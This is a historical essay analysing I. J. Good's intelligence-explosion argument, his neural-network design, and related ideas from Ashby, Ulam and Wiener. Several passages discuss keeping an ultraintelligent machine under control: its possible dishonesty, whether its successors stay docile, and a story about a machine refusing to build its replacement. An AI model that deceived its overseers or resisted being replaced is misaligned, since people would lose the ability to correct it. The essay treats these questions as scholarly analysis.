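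The general problem is real, though. If a solution has 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values, there are 100 to the power of 1,000 possible combinations. Even a machine that tested a million of them every microsecond would take a number of years nearly 2,000 digits long to test them all. If the machine could find the right value of each component separately, it would need at most 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one test a second. If each test could rule out half of the remaining combinations, fewer than 7,000 tests would be enough.

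Success therefore depends on whether a problem can be divided into parts. Ashby believed that social and economic problems often can be, at least for a while, but he admitted that nobody had adequately explored the question. He opened the paper by saying that construction could start immediately. By the end he claimed only that the possibility of success was "still open", and his arguments support this weaker claim much better than the first.

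Ashby showed that a designer can build a selector better than himself, provided that he can recognise a solution. He did not propose giving an amplifier the problem of designing a better amplifier. Nothing in his principle rules that out, but the amplifier would need a suitable test. Counting the unemployed is easy, but to test whether a machine is more intelligent than its maker, the amplifier would have to build or simulate each candidate and set it hard problems, and the answers would need checking too.

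### Ulam's report of a "singularity"

Von Neumann died in February 1957. In the memoir *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, for instance by growing without limit.

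Vinge quoted this remark in 1993. It doesn't mention machine intelligence, and neither do the sentences around it. Just before it, Ulam describes von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and just after it he turns to von Neumann's sense of humour. Ulam discusses von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata several pages later, without connecting it to the singularity. The remark makes at most one of the four claims set out at the start, that what follows can't be foreseen. It also describes an acceleration, but one that people could bring about by themselves.

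Ulam's sentence about the singularity does not give von Neumann's exact words. Ulam put quotation marks around the comment on science but not around this sentence, and he did not date the conversation or say which of them chose the word. Burden credits von Neumann with first using the term, in the 1950s, for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid, which is more definite than Ulam's sentence allows. A draft from December 1957, which accompanies Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), already has the sentence in the same words, so the wording was not a late editorial change. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word" of it.

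In June 1955 von Neumann published the essay *Can We Survive Technology* in *Fortune* magazine, describing a rapidly maturing crisis. He argued that the industrial revolution had been able to spread safely into new territory for two centuries but was now running out of room. He worried that the earth had become too small and too poorly organised for its technology.

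## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument, 1951 to 1965

Von Neumann described a machine that could build, McCulloch one that could build and learn, and Ashby one that could select better than its designer. Unlike them, I. J. Good described a machine whose task was to design a better designer. He did so in a lecture at IBM in December 1958 and returned to the idea in print in 1962 and 1965.

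Good, born in 1916, was a British mathematician who spent part of the Second World War breaking codes. Nick Bostrom describes him as the chief statistician of Turing's team in *Superintelligence*, excerpted on Bookmate. As a Bayesian, Good treated a probability as a degree of belief, to be revised as evidence comes in. Gizmodo reports that he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, because otherwise no evidence could have changed his mind. He also attached odds and prices to his ideas about machines, which makes them easier to check than most speculation of the period.

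Good's argument is at least six years older than its usual date of 1965, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* also gives. He had published it twice by April 1963, when he finished the first draft of the 1965 paper. That paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963.

### A remark in a book review

The earliest of his own texts that Good cited when he later wrote about an explosion was a book review. Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, recommended the physicist D. R. Hartree's lectures, *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. Hartree had an open mind about whether machines would ever "think for themselves", which Good took to mean handling symbols in a useful but unpredictable way. Good replied that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though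 perhaps inconveniently, because it was "a question of producing a suitable programme". He added that the machine would need some randomness, which a list of random numbers in its store could supply.

He then speculated, in two sentences of his own, that a nearly human, or perhaps superhuman, machine could become "a modern oracle", and that a machine would probably cross the line from man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it could do its own programming. He remarked that such thoughts would not have suited the book's matter-of-fact style.

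This review, which Good cited in later work, doesn't contain the intelligence explosion argument. He made the claim about machines surpassing people and connected it with machine design, but he didn't suggest that a machine able to program itself would go on to program something better. The connection is ambiguous. Self-programming might be a sign that a machine has caught up with people or the means by which it overtakes them, and only the second reading leads towards his later argument.

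If the computers of 1948 lacked only the right program, as his remark about older machines suggested, a machine could improve itself without new parts, as fast as it could write instructions. Good didn't draw this conclusion, and in his later texts he usually imagined improvement as larger machines and more equipment, which take longer to provide.

### The lecture at IBM

Good's argument first appears in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), IBM's printing of a lecture he gave at its laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. Most of the lecture is about the brain and the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart without anyone programming the differences into it.

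Good also defined learning in a way that bears directly on self-improvement. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying the procedure is itself a procedure, which Good called type II, and the organisation might learn to improve that as well, "and so on". The simple board-game programs of the time learned only in the first sense, because their rule for adjusting themselves stayed fixed.

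Good saw that a machine improving itself in this way must be able to recognise an improvement. Statisticians could already measure how well a machine had separated things into clusters, but nobody had such a measure for most other tasks. He suggested that the machine should favour simple hypotheses, and thought even a crude measure of simplicity would be important. A machine with such a test could "reward" itself and get better without anyone marking its answers. Ashby's amplifier had also needed a test, but its designer supplied it.

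On the last page, Good introduced the explosion. He supposed that someone had designed a good enough machine at a cost of, say, $100 million, a thousand times the $100,000 grant he credited Rosenblatt's publicity with attracting. People could then use the machine to design a better one, and at this point, Good told his audience, an "explosion" would "clearly" occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good concluded that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

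In this passage, Good says the explosion will "clearly" happen, but he doesn't argue for it or define "good enough". If it means good enough to design a better machine, the first redesign follows automatically. The explosion doesn't, because the second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third no better than the second.

Good also thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a critical size. If so, there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. This could happen within a few years even if no machine ever designed another, because the last increase in size would make the difference and factories could then make many copies. Good therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, since this would lengthen the transition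 and give people time to adapt.

This advice is an early case for approaching powerful machines gradually, but it doesn't fit well with its premise. If nothing below the critical size is much use, early simulations won't be much use either, and society will have little to adapt to. The advice makes sense if ordinary computers can achieve some intermediate skills by working differently from the brain. Good believed they could, and pointed to the limited success they had already had.

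Good guessed that developing a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". Counted from the lecture, that gives a range from 1972 to 1988, with 1978 in the middle. The guess assumed that someone would do it within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. He mentioned the huge number of neurons (nerve cells) in the human cortex as a reason to doubt an early date, and added that a chimpanzee has almost as many, so numbers alone evidently don't produce a human mind. In favour of an early date, he expected electronic components perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and he thought engineers could direct their search more intelligently than evolution had.

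### From a lizard to Newton

In 1958 Good had started from a machine that was already good enough. Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for the 1962 anthology *The Scientist Speculates*, sketched how people might reach that point:

1. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
2. At many times the expense, build one with that of a human baby.
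3. For a further small percentage, reach the level of the baby Newton "and better".
4. Educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Good believed that building a machine equivalent to a lizard would be the hardest part of reaching human intelligence. He reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and that its ancestors spent only about a million of them in human form. But this leaves out the time between the lizard and the first humans, and the ancestors of mammals and lizards separated more than 300 million years ago. That is still less than a tenth of the history of life, so a weaker version of his conclusion holds if evolutionary time is a fair guide to engineering difficulty. His own example suggests that it's a poor guide, because computers could already play draughts, which he said a small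 lizard was totally unable to do, while nobody had built a machine equivalent to a lizard.

Step 4 is more specific than anything in the earlier texts. Von Neumann's automaton carried a description of itself but couldn't understand it, whereas Good's machine would study its own construction as a student studies engineering, then use what it learned to write a new design.

Once it did this, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". Good expected rapid monthly progress on pressing problems, including medicine and information retrieval, and thought that human scientists might become less important. In a note he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever happened in any science. This is a claim about the output of research, and it could come true without machines becoming steadily more intelligent, since a thousand equally able artificial Newtons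 might be enough.

Good expected such machines both to create problems and to help with them. They would eliminate disease, which would bring overpopulation, and design efficient low-grade robots, which would bring unemployment. They would therefore need to make useful political and economic suggestions, and he thought people might listen if the machines came in impressive enough boxes. He also considered the objection that machines have no motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that perhaps machines could feel after all.

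He also wanted there to be eventually only one of these oracles, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to merge. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote, at least partly in fun. But this would leave the matter to the machines rather than the United Nations, and Good gave no reason to think that two machines built by rival governments would prefer to merge, or that the merged machine would accept the United Nations' control.

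Good guessed that "all this will come to pass" in 1978, 20 years after the IBM lecture. He also estimated the cost, based on the number of neurons in the human cortex, and thought it was low.

### The argument of 1965

The table shows how the claim changed from one text to the next.

| Year | Machine that starts the process | What follows | Good's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | One that can do its own programming | Machines superior to people, with no explosion | None |
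| 1959 | One "good enough" to design a better machine | An "explosion", with machines taking over science and technology | 1978, within a range of 1972 to 1988 |
| 1962 | An artificial Newton or better, taught its own construction | Explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | One that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | An "intelligence explosion" | More probably than not by the end of the century |

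In 1965 Good first described the explosion as one of intelligence itself. He also required much more of the machine that would start it, which he defined as one that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Its skill at design followed from that definition, whereas in 1959 he had to assume it. But such a machine is harder to build, so the 1965 argument depends more on whether people can build one at all.

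The argument has six steps:

1. People can build a machine with ordinary human intellectual attainments.
2. If they can do that, they can build an ultraintelligent machine for about twice the cost.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine is far better at it than any person.
4. It could therefore design machines better than itself.
5. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
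6. People would never need to make another invention, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good put steps 3 to 6 in a single paragraph that later writers often quote. Step 2 comes shortly afterwards, in his reply to an objection, and is easy to miss.

B. V. Bowden, a British computing expert, had objected on television in August 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He took Bowden's remark as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

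Much of Good's argument depends on the figure of two. If ultraintelligence cost a thousand times as much as an ordinary artificial mind, someone would have to pay for a machine that made no economic sense and then find a thousand times the money for its successor. Good didn't defend the figure, but the 1962 essay, where Newton costs only slightly more than any other baby, suggests what he may have had in mind. Newton's brain was made of the same materials as everyone else's, so genius seems to add little to the cost. This is a fair reason to expect an artificial Newton soon after an artificial ordinary person, provided that someone knows what to change. It doesn't support expecting a machine that far surpasses Newton at physics and everyone else at everything else, because nature has never produced such a mind.

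Speed might help, because an ordinary artificial mind with components a million times as fast as neurons could do a year's thinking in about half a minute, though the thinking might still be ordinary. Good also left out an easier answer to Bowden, which is that the owner of one educated machine could copy it instead of educating each new one from the beginning, as parents must do with children.

Step 3 follows from the definition, and step 4 nearly does. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is the best they could design. Since the machine is far better than people at designing machines, it should be able to design one better than itself.

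This reasoning is flawed, however, because the definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", and no single man would have built it. Good expected that many people would have "talked big" and others "built small" before the machine reached the drawing board. A machine could be a better engineer than any individual and still be worse than several thousand engineers working for twenty years with a large budget. One way to repair the argument is to assume that many copies of the machine are run, which costs more. Another is to require the machine to surpass whole institutions, which makes it harder to build.

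Superior skill also doesn't always lead to a superior product. The machine might use it to make an equally intelligent successor at a tenth of the price. This would make copies affordable and matter enormously to the economy, but it wouldn't yet be an increase in intelligence.

### From "could" to "explosion"

Gizmodo calls the famous paragraph a "simple and elegant proof". That description fits step 3 but not step 5, where Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion and gave no further reason.

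The reasoning behind step 4 works only once. It shows that the first ultraintelligent machine can improve on its own design because worse designers produced that design. The second machine has a much better designer, so the same reasoning doesn't show that it can produce a third that is better still. From there on, the argument depends on something like Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which the definition doesn't contain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky quotes Good's paragraph at the start of a long discussion of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a mind gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He calls the subject an open problem, whereas Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

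By Good's own figures, this process could slow down. If each further step cost twice as much as the one before, as the step from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence did, then starting from the $100 million of 1959, the tenth successor would cost about $100 billion. The explosion would then continue only as long as the machines paid for themselves or found cheaper designs. Good was aware of this in 1962, when he asked for a machine that was "far more economical" as well as larger, but he dropped that phrase from his 1965 statement.

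The machine must also be willing to make the improvements. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that it could instead "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". He had already suggested in 1962 that a selfish machine might improve itself by becoming larger.

This deals with a machine that is worried about unemployment. It's less convincing for one that wants to remain as it is, since a machine changed beyond recognition might count as a replacement. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good also raised a difficulty with growth. A brain, real or artificial, with more than a certain number of neurons might face insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can grow too large to manage. He observed that this would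 explain why genius is close to madness and why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but he preferred other explanations. Geniuses and madmen are often maltreated in childhood, and head size may be limited simply because a larger head would make the body top-heavy.

The same essay contains his fullest discussion of a possible ceiling on machine intelligence. Good admitted that he might be wrong and that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and for other work that needs an immense memory but little intelligence. Such machines would still transform research and trade. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. If machines could go no further, the main hope for an explosion would be specially bred men and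 women of unprecedented genius. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and added that if there was one, it might last only until these geniuses worked on the problem.

"Odds on" means a probability above one half, which is a modest degree of confidence. This is hard to reconcile with "unquestionably", which Good used both in this essay and in 1965, unless he meant that the explosion would certainly follow if there were no ceiling. That reading makes his claim easier to defend, but the explosion itself remains just as uncertain.

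An editor of the anthology raised a different doubt in a bracketed note at the end of the essay. Some scientific problems, the editor suggested, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a long time. The editor's example, psychical research, is now dated, but the general point also applies to step 6. Machines could free people from the need to invent only if they could do everything that invention requires, including experiments that take years however clever the experimenter is.

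In 1965 Good gave only one overall probability. He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would be their last necessary invention, because it would lead to an intelligence explosion. This prediction combines several claims, so each has to be more likely than the whole. If the only uncertain steps were a human-level machine before 2001, the doubling premise and the explosion, and all three were equally likely given the steps before them, each would need a probability of about 80 percent to make the whole prediction more probable than not.

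No such machine arrived in the twentieth century. The forecast was already more cautious than the one from 1962, since Good now expected that by about 1980 the best results would come from people and computers working closely together. He hoped these results would encourage donors to pay for the next stage. That year he also wrote an article for a wider audience, "Logic of Man and Machine", in *New Scientist*. *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (Toon, 2016) describes it as an answer to people who believed that no machine could ever match human intelligence.

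### What the machine would be worth

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive, so he tried to estimate its value. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good called this amount a keynes and valued the machine at a million keyneses, or a megakeynes. He thought this valuation might not be extravagant because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

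Good estimated that simulating all of a man's neurons, at ten dollars each, would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, a thousandth of a keynes, and he thought even that might be difficult to raise "without first building the machine!"

The sum is short:

- Value of success: 1 megakeynes = 10¹⁷ pounds.
- Money available: 1 millikeynes = 10⁸ pounds.
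- Break-even chance of success: 10⁸ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a thousand million.

Good's printed figure is harder to establish. A circulating transcription of the paper has "108" with a note to check the superscript. The figure is a probability, so it cannot exceed one, and the likeliest reading is 10⁻⁸. If that is right, Good asked for ten times the break-even chance, which gives an expected return of ten pounds for every pound spent. He may have wanted a margin or been careless with a power of ten. Either way, the project would justify its cost even if it were almost certain to fail.

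The calculation is much more sensitive to the chance that the machine is harmful, which Good mentioned but left out. He wrote that the machine is worth far more than Keynes "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value might be negative. Suppose a harmful machine would cost the world a megakeynes and a helpful one would bring it the same amount. If a successful project has a 40 percent chance of producing a harmful machine, the expected value of success falls to a fifth of a megakeynes, and the project still needs only a five in a thousand million chance of success to break even. At 50 percent, the expected value is zero. Above that, every pound spent on the project makes the world worse off on average, and a better chance of success increases the expected loss.

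The acceptable risk is lower if the possible harm is greater than the possible benefit. If a harmful machine would do ten times as much damage as a beneficial one would do good, building it would be a mistake if the chance of harm were above one in eleven. Good's enormous estimate of the benefit is therefore of very little use in deciding whether to build the machine without an estimate of how likely it is to benefit people.

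### Docility and survival

Good answered that question in 1965 with a condition only half a sentence long. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

For this to work, the machine must know how people could control it and be willing to tell them, and people must be able to understand the answer. Good partly addressed the last requirement elsewhere in the paper, where he wanted the machine to be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. But a fluent machine could still be dishonest, and people would find it hard to check its advice if it far surpassed them at every intellectual activity.

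This reasoning is also circular, because people are to learn from the machine how to control it, but it will tell them only if it is already docile. They therefore have to make the first machine docile by their own methods, without its help. Good had come closer to saying this in the IBM lecture, when he said the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. He didn't explain how to do this in either text. In the 1965 paper, people educate the machine partly by reward and punishment, much as they would a child, but this doesn't reliably make children docile.

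Good's condition of docility covers only the first machine, but the explosion consists of its successors. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If he couldn't guess their principles, he couldn't be sure that the later machines would be docile too. The first machine might deliberately make them so, since a docile designer could be expected to want docile successors, but it would need to be as good at making machines docile as at making them clever. Good came closest in the paper to claiming that people can't foresee what follows when he wrote about unguessable principles and called the transformation of society unimaginable, but he didn't develop the idea.

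Good mentioned that the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether machines might feel pain, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it became obsolete. In an intelligence explosion, this last question would arise every time a new model replaced an old one.

The paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", a view that Good abandoned late in life. The closest he comes to giving a reason is his hope that the machines might solve the social problems they created, as well as those "created by microbes and men". To support his claim, he needed to show that people couldn't survive these problems by themselves, and that a machine built early would be safer than one built later, when people knew more about how to control it. He argued for neither. In 1959 he had wanted a longer transition so that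 people could adapt. Wanting a slow transition is consistent with wanting an early start, but the transition would be hard to slow down if the explosion began with the first successful machine.

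## How Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be built

The intelligence explosion takes up only a few pages of Good's 1965 paper. Most of the rest is a theory of how the brain holds memories and meanings. Good thought people would have to understand the brain, or human thought, better before they could design an ultraintelligent machine, and he expected the first one to resemble its makers.

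### A network, a computer and a store of information

The main part of the machine would be an artificial neural network with a vast number of units working at the same time, which Good called "ultraparallel". He suggested that the units might communicate by tiny short-range radios, and that the accuracy of the tuning could represent the strength of each connection. An ordinary computer would do work that people could already reduce to exact rules, and the machine would also have a large but slower information store. Good had described a similar combination in his 1958 lecture, where he compared the computer to the conscious mind and the network to the unconscious.

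Good wanted so many units because he thought speed alone would not be enough. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about five billion neurons by his count, and he expected computers to switch about a million times as fast as a neuron. If every neuron worked at once, a computer that did one thing at a time would be 5,000 times slower than the brain. This calculation is cruder than any in the paper because it counts one firing of a neuron as one computer operation. Good also admitted that a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain, whose parts are unreliable.

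His other reason was recall. He estimated that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime. Computers could already store that many, but finding the right one was hard. Nerve signals travel too slowly for the brain to search its memories one at a time, so it must search them all at once, as someone in a theatre calls out for a doctor instead of asking each person in turn. Good found support in the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of why some words are so much more common than others. The explanation requires the effort of finding a word to grow with the logarithm of its frequency rank. The 10,000th most common word would then take four times as much effort to find as the tenth, whereas a one-by-one search would take a thousand times as much.

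Suppose a machine has a vocabulary of 30,000 words and must record how strongly each pair is associated. It needs 30,000 × 29,999 ÷ 2 numbers, or about 450 million. Good thought it hardly practical for an ordinary computer to keep so many quickly accessible. It could keep a list of close associates for each word, but recalling something from several clues would be slow, because the computer would have to compare long lists. A network with one unit for each word would need nearly 900 million connections, one in each direction for every pair, and most would be idle at any moment.

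A modern computer can easily hold 450 million numbers, so this figure is no longer an argument against using ordinary machines. Good's related point about combinations has lasted better. Clues interact. For example, "hot" and "dog" together suggest a food that neither word suggests alone. With 30,000 words, there are about 4.5 trillion groups of three. He therefore wanted a network that spread each word over many units and used each unit for many words.

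### Hebb's cell assembly

This idea came from psychology. In *The Organization of Behavior*, the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb (1949) started from the puzzle that some patients did well on intelligence tests after surgeons had removed large parts of their brains. One man had an IQ of at least 160 after losing a prefrontal lobe, and one woman scored 115 without the right half of her cortex. Hebb concluded that a concept, once formed, can survive brain damage that would have prevented it from forming, and that no single cell is essential to it.

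In his theory, a frequently repeated experience slowly builds a "cell-assembly", a scattered group of cells that can act briefly as a unit and help to excite other groups. The cells form a group because the connection between two cells grows more effective when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. A train of thought is a series of assemblies, and the previous assembly and the senses usually act together to arouse the next one.

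Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, pointed out that Hebb's network would not work as described. Its cells could only excite one another, so the more cells were firing, the more easily each could fire others. Activity would either die out or spread until every cell was firing as fast as it could. Milner added cells that inhibit their neighbours. In his example, one cell could fire ten others without inhibition. As activity spreads, inhibition blocks nine impulses out of ten, so each firing cell sets off one other on average, and total activity stays level. He also proposed that a cell which receives impulses without firing remains easier to fire for many seconds, an effect he called priming.

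Good kept the inhibition and added a control centre deep in the brain, which would quieten the cortex when it was too active and excite it when it was too quiet. This would let one assembly dominate at a time.

### How one thought leads to the next

An assembly lasts about half a second before it tires. If nothing of it remained, each thought could depend only on the thought just before it and on the senses. Good therefore assumed that an assembly contains subassemblies, which are smaller, more densely connected groups of neurons. When the assembly breaks up, some subassemblies keep firing, typically for about ten seconds and sometimes for several minutes, without reaching consciousness.

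Two assemblies are associated if they share subassemblies. If "ferry" and "boat" share some, thinking of a ferry leaves part of the "boat" assembly active, which makes the rest easier to set off. The effects of several recent thoughts add up, but a subassembly that all of them share should count only once. Suppose "ferry" shares subassemblies of total strength 8 with "boat", "harbour" shares subassemblies of total strength 6 with "boat", and subassemblies of total strength 2 are common to all three. Together, "ferry" and "harbour" push "boat" with a strength of 8 + 6 − 2 = 12. The assembly that receives the strongest total push, including a contribution from the control centre, is the most likely to fire next.

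Good tested the idea against the example of people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. If the brain has one assembly for each digit, the current digit can't be enough to determine the next, because in 3.14159 the digit 1 comes before a 4 and then before a 5. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the part that someone has learned, the last six digits always determine the next one. For instance, 5 follows 415926. Good supposed that each digit's subassemblies die out at different times, so those still active indicate which digits came recently and how long ago. The theory predicts that someone who recites too slowly will lose their place.

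He also estimated how much of the cortex one word uses. The method came from a filing system that he had described in the 1958 lecture, in which each index term has its own random set of holes on a punched card. A document with twenty terms gets all twenty sets on the same card, and the cards can differ most from one another when half the positions have holes. If each term uses a fraction p of the positions, then:

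- The chance that one term misses a given position is 1 − p.
- The chance that all twenty miss it is (1 − p)²⁰, which should equal one half.
- So p = 1 − 2^(−1/20), which is about 0.034, or roughly a thirtieth.

Good chose twenty because the game of twenty questions is reasonably fair, which suggests that about twenty clues can identify something. Each word would then involve about 170 million neurons. He called the result "not much better than a guess". Each word would involve about a fifteenth of the cortex with ten clues and about a fifty-eighth with forty. The comparison with cards is also loose, because a card carries all twenty patterns at once, while Good's cortex has only one dominant assembly at a time.

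The estimate does explain how new associations could start. If two unrelated words each use a thirtieth of the cortex, they share about one neuron in 900 by chance, or more than five million neurons. When the two words occur together, the connections among these shared neurons grow stronger and a subassembly begins to form. Six unrelated words would share only about seven neurons, and seven words would probably share none, so the brain can directly link only a limited number of things in this way. Good didn't think this limit mattered much, since statisticians usually find they can ignore interactions among so many factors.

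### Teaching the machine

Good wanted a human instructor to teach the machine by reward and punishment. He thought the machine should have sight, touch and perhaps artificial limbs, because concrete activities are easier to teach. He considered the way a baby first becomes familiar with objects and sounds more remarkable than anything it learns later, so he expected most of the struggle to be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape.

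Learning would change the strengths of the artificial synapses, the connections between units. Each synapse would have a fixed set of possible strengths, like the settings on a dial, and would follow two rules:

- When it helps to make a unit fire, or to stop it from firing, it has a small chance of moving up one step.
- When it goes unused for a certain time, it has a small chance of moving down one step.

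If 100,000 synapses take part in a thought and each has one chance in a thousand of moving up one step in strength, about a hundred grow stronger each time the thought occurs. A single experience therefore changes the network only slightly, and it takes about a thousand repetitions to raise the synapses by an average of one step. If every synapse moved up at every use, the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful, because each thought involves so much of the network. Good also made strong synapses more likely to weaken and less likely to strengthen, which keeps them from all reaching the maximum.

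The downward steps account for forgetting. They may also explain why a story can become stereotyped when someone tells it repeatedly. Each telling renews the main connections, while some of the weaker subassemblies, which carry the detail, drop away.

These rules take no account of feedback from a teacher. A synapse gets stronger if it helped to fire or inhibit a unit, whether the machine's answer was right or wrong. Good mentioned pleasure centres in the brain whose function is reinforcement, but he didn't explain how a reward would reach the synapses responsible for a good answer but not the millions of others active at the same time.

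### Why meaning saves space

A pulse sent along a noisy line arrives distorted, and the receiving equipment can replace it with a clean one. Good called this regeneration and thought listeners do it repeatedly, by turning sounds into words and words into meanings. Each step discards detail, which is why people often remember what somebody meant but seldom the exact wording.

Discarding detail too early causes mistakes. A listener who misses one sound may do better to keep several possibilities open until they hear the rest of the word. Good called this probabilistic regeneration, and used the example of recognising a cow to show how such judgements support one another. A brown patch is more likely to be a cow if it has four things like legs than if it has six, and each of those things is more likely to be a leg if it is attached to something like a cow. He thought the degree of activity in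 a subassembly in the brain could represent how probable some property is.

Good also estimated how much the brain saves by storing meanings instead of wordings. If people can express every proposition in 100 ways and the brain stores each wording separately, it needs 10,000 links to connect two propositions, one for each pair of wordings. It needs only one link if it stores a single meaning for each proposition. This saves a factor of 100 in storing the propositions and 10,000 in storing the associations between them.

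Good said that the figure of 100 wordings per proposition was a pure guess. With ten wordings, the second saving would be only a factor of 100. The calculation also leaves out the links between each wording and its meaning. If each proposition leads to 100 others, including these links reduces the overall saving in connections to a factor of about 5,000, which is still very large.

Good then proposed a way to measure what a statement means to a particular listener. For each thought that might come next, he divided its probability if the listener has heard that the statement is true by its probability if the listener has heard that it is false, and took the logarithm of the result. If "it is raining" makes a thought of umbrellas ten times as likely as "it is not raining" does, the score for that thought is 1 in base-10 logarithms. The full set of scores, for all possible thoughts and circumstances,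 represents the meaning. Good didn't compare hearing the statement with hearing nothing, because the result would then depend on how far the listener already believed it.

### What the theory adds to the explosion argument

The theory applies only to the first ultraintelligent machine, because Good expected machines to design all the later ones on principles he could not guess. It supports the claim that people could build the first one, but does not address how much better each successor would be. The argument for an intelligence explosion would still hold if the theory were false, as long as some other design worked.

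There was little evidence even for Good's account of the first machine. He wanted mathematical proof that a very large number of distinct assemblies could exist in one network. Failing that, he suggested experiments with a network of about 50 by 10,000 by 10,000 units, as many as the cortex has neurons, beginning on a small scale. Huyck and Passmore say in a later review that biological, theoretical and simulation data have increasingly supported Hebb's assemblies. But those data don't show that Good's subassemblies exist or that a machine built from them would be ultraintelligent.

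Two of Good's remarks about design bear on later machines, though he didn't apply them there. He guessed that a well-designed machine of a billion components might be as good as a carelessly designed one of ten trillion. If so, a machine that surpassed its designers might make an equally able successor with a ten-thousandth of the parts. He also warned that, without better theory, finding the right settings for a network might take too much experimentation to be practical. A machine that designed its successor would face the same problem, and a successor with different wiring might need to be taught before anyone could tell whether it was an improvement. Each round of design could therefore be much slower than the designer's thinking.

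### Good's design and present neural networks

Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, resemble Good's design in several ways. They store what they have learned in billions of connection strengths and run on chips that do many calculations at once. They represent a word or an idea across many units, and developers often connect them to ordinary software for calculation and search. They can also relate words that seldom appear together. Good hoped his machine would do this too, observing that "ferry" and "bus" both go with "fare".

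Language models learn quite differently from the machine Good proposed. He left open the question of which synapses to reward. Backpropagation, the usual training method, addresses it by calculating which way to adjust each connection to reduce the network's error. The strengths of Good's synapses would change at random and keep changing for as long as the machine was in use, whereas a language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training. Developers do use rewards, but usually after the model has learned to predict the next word in an immense quantity of text. Standard models also have no assemblies that fire for half a second and then tire. They learned to write fluent prose without the stage Good expected to be the hardest, in which a machine becomes as familiar with the physical world as an ape.

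## How researchers and critics answered, 1960 to 1987

While Good was working out how people might build an ultraintelligent machine, other researchers were arguing about whether a machine could do anything its programmers had not put into it. If it could not, the design loop would never start, because no machine could design anything beyond its makers' ideas. The best-known exchange was in the journal *Science* in 1960, between Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), and Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program had learned to play better than he did.

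### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put in. He noted that this belief reassured people that they could always interfere with a machine and change its course. Checkers machines that reviewed their past games and adjusted their own scoring were already a counterexample. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

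Wiener arranged such abilities in levels, starting with tactics within a single game, then the choice of a strategy, then a judgement about how much of the past record still applies, and so on. Engineers had built good machines at the lowest level and were starting on machines that improve their policy by learning. He saw no definite limit to the levels machines might reach, though he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, even if that level kept rising. At IBM, Good had described a similar hierarchy, in which an organisation learns to improve its own way of learning. But in Wiener's account engineers add the levels, and he credited only the brain with the capacity to "modify itself into a new machine".

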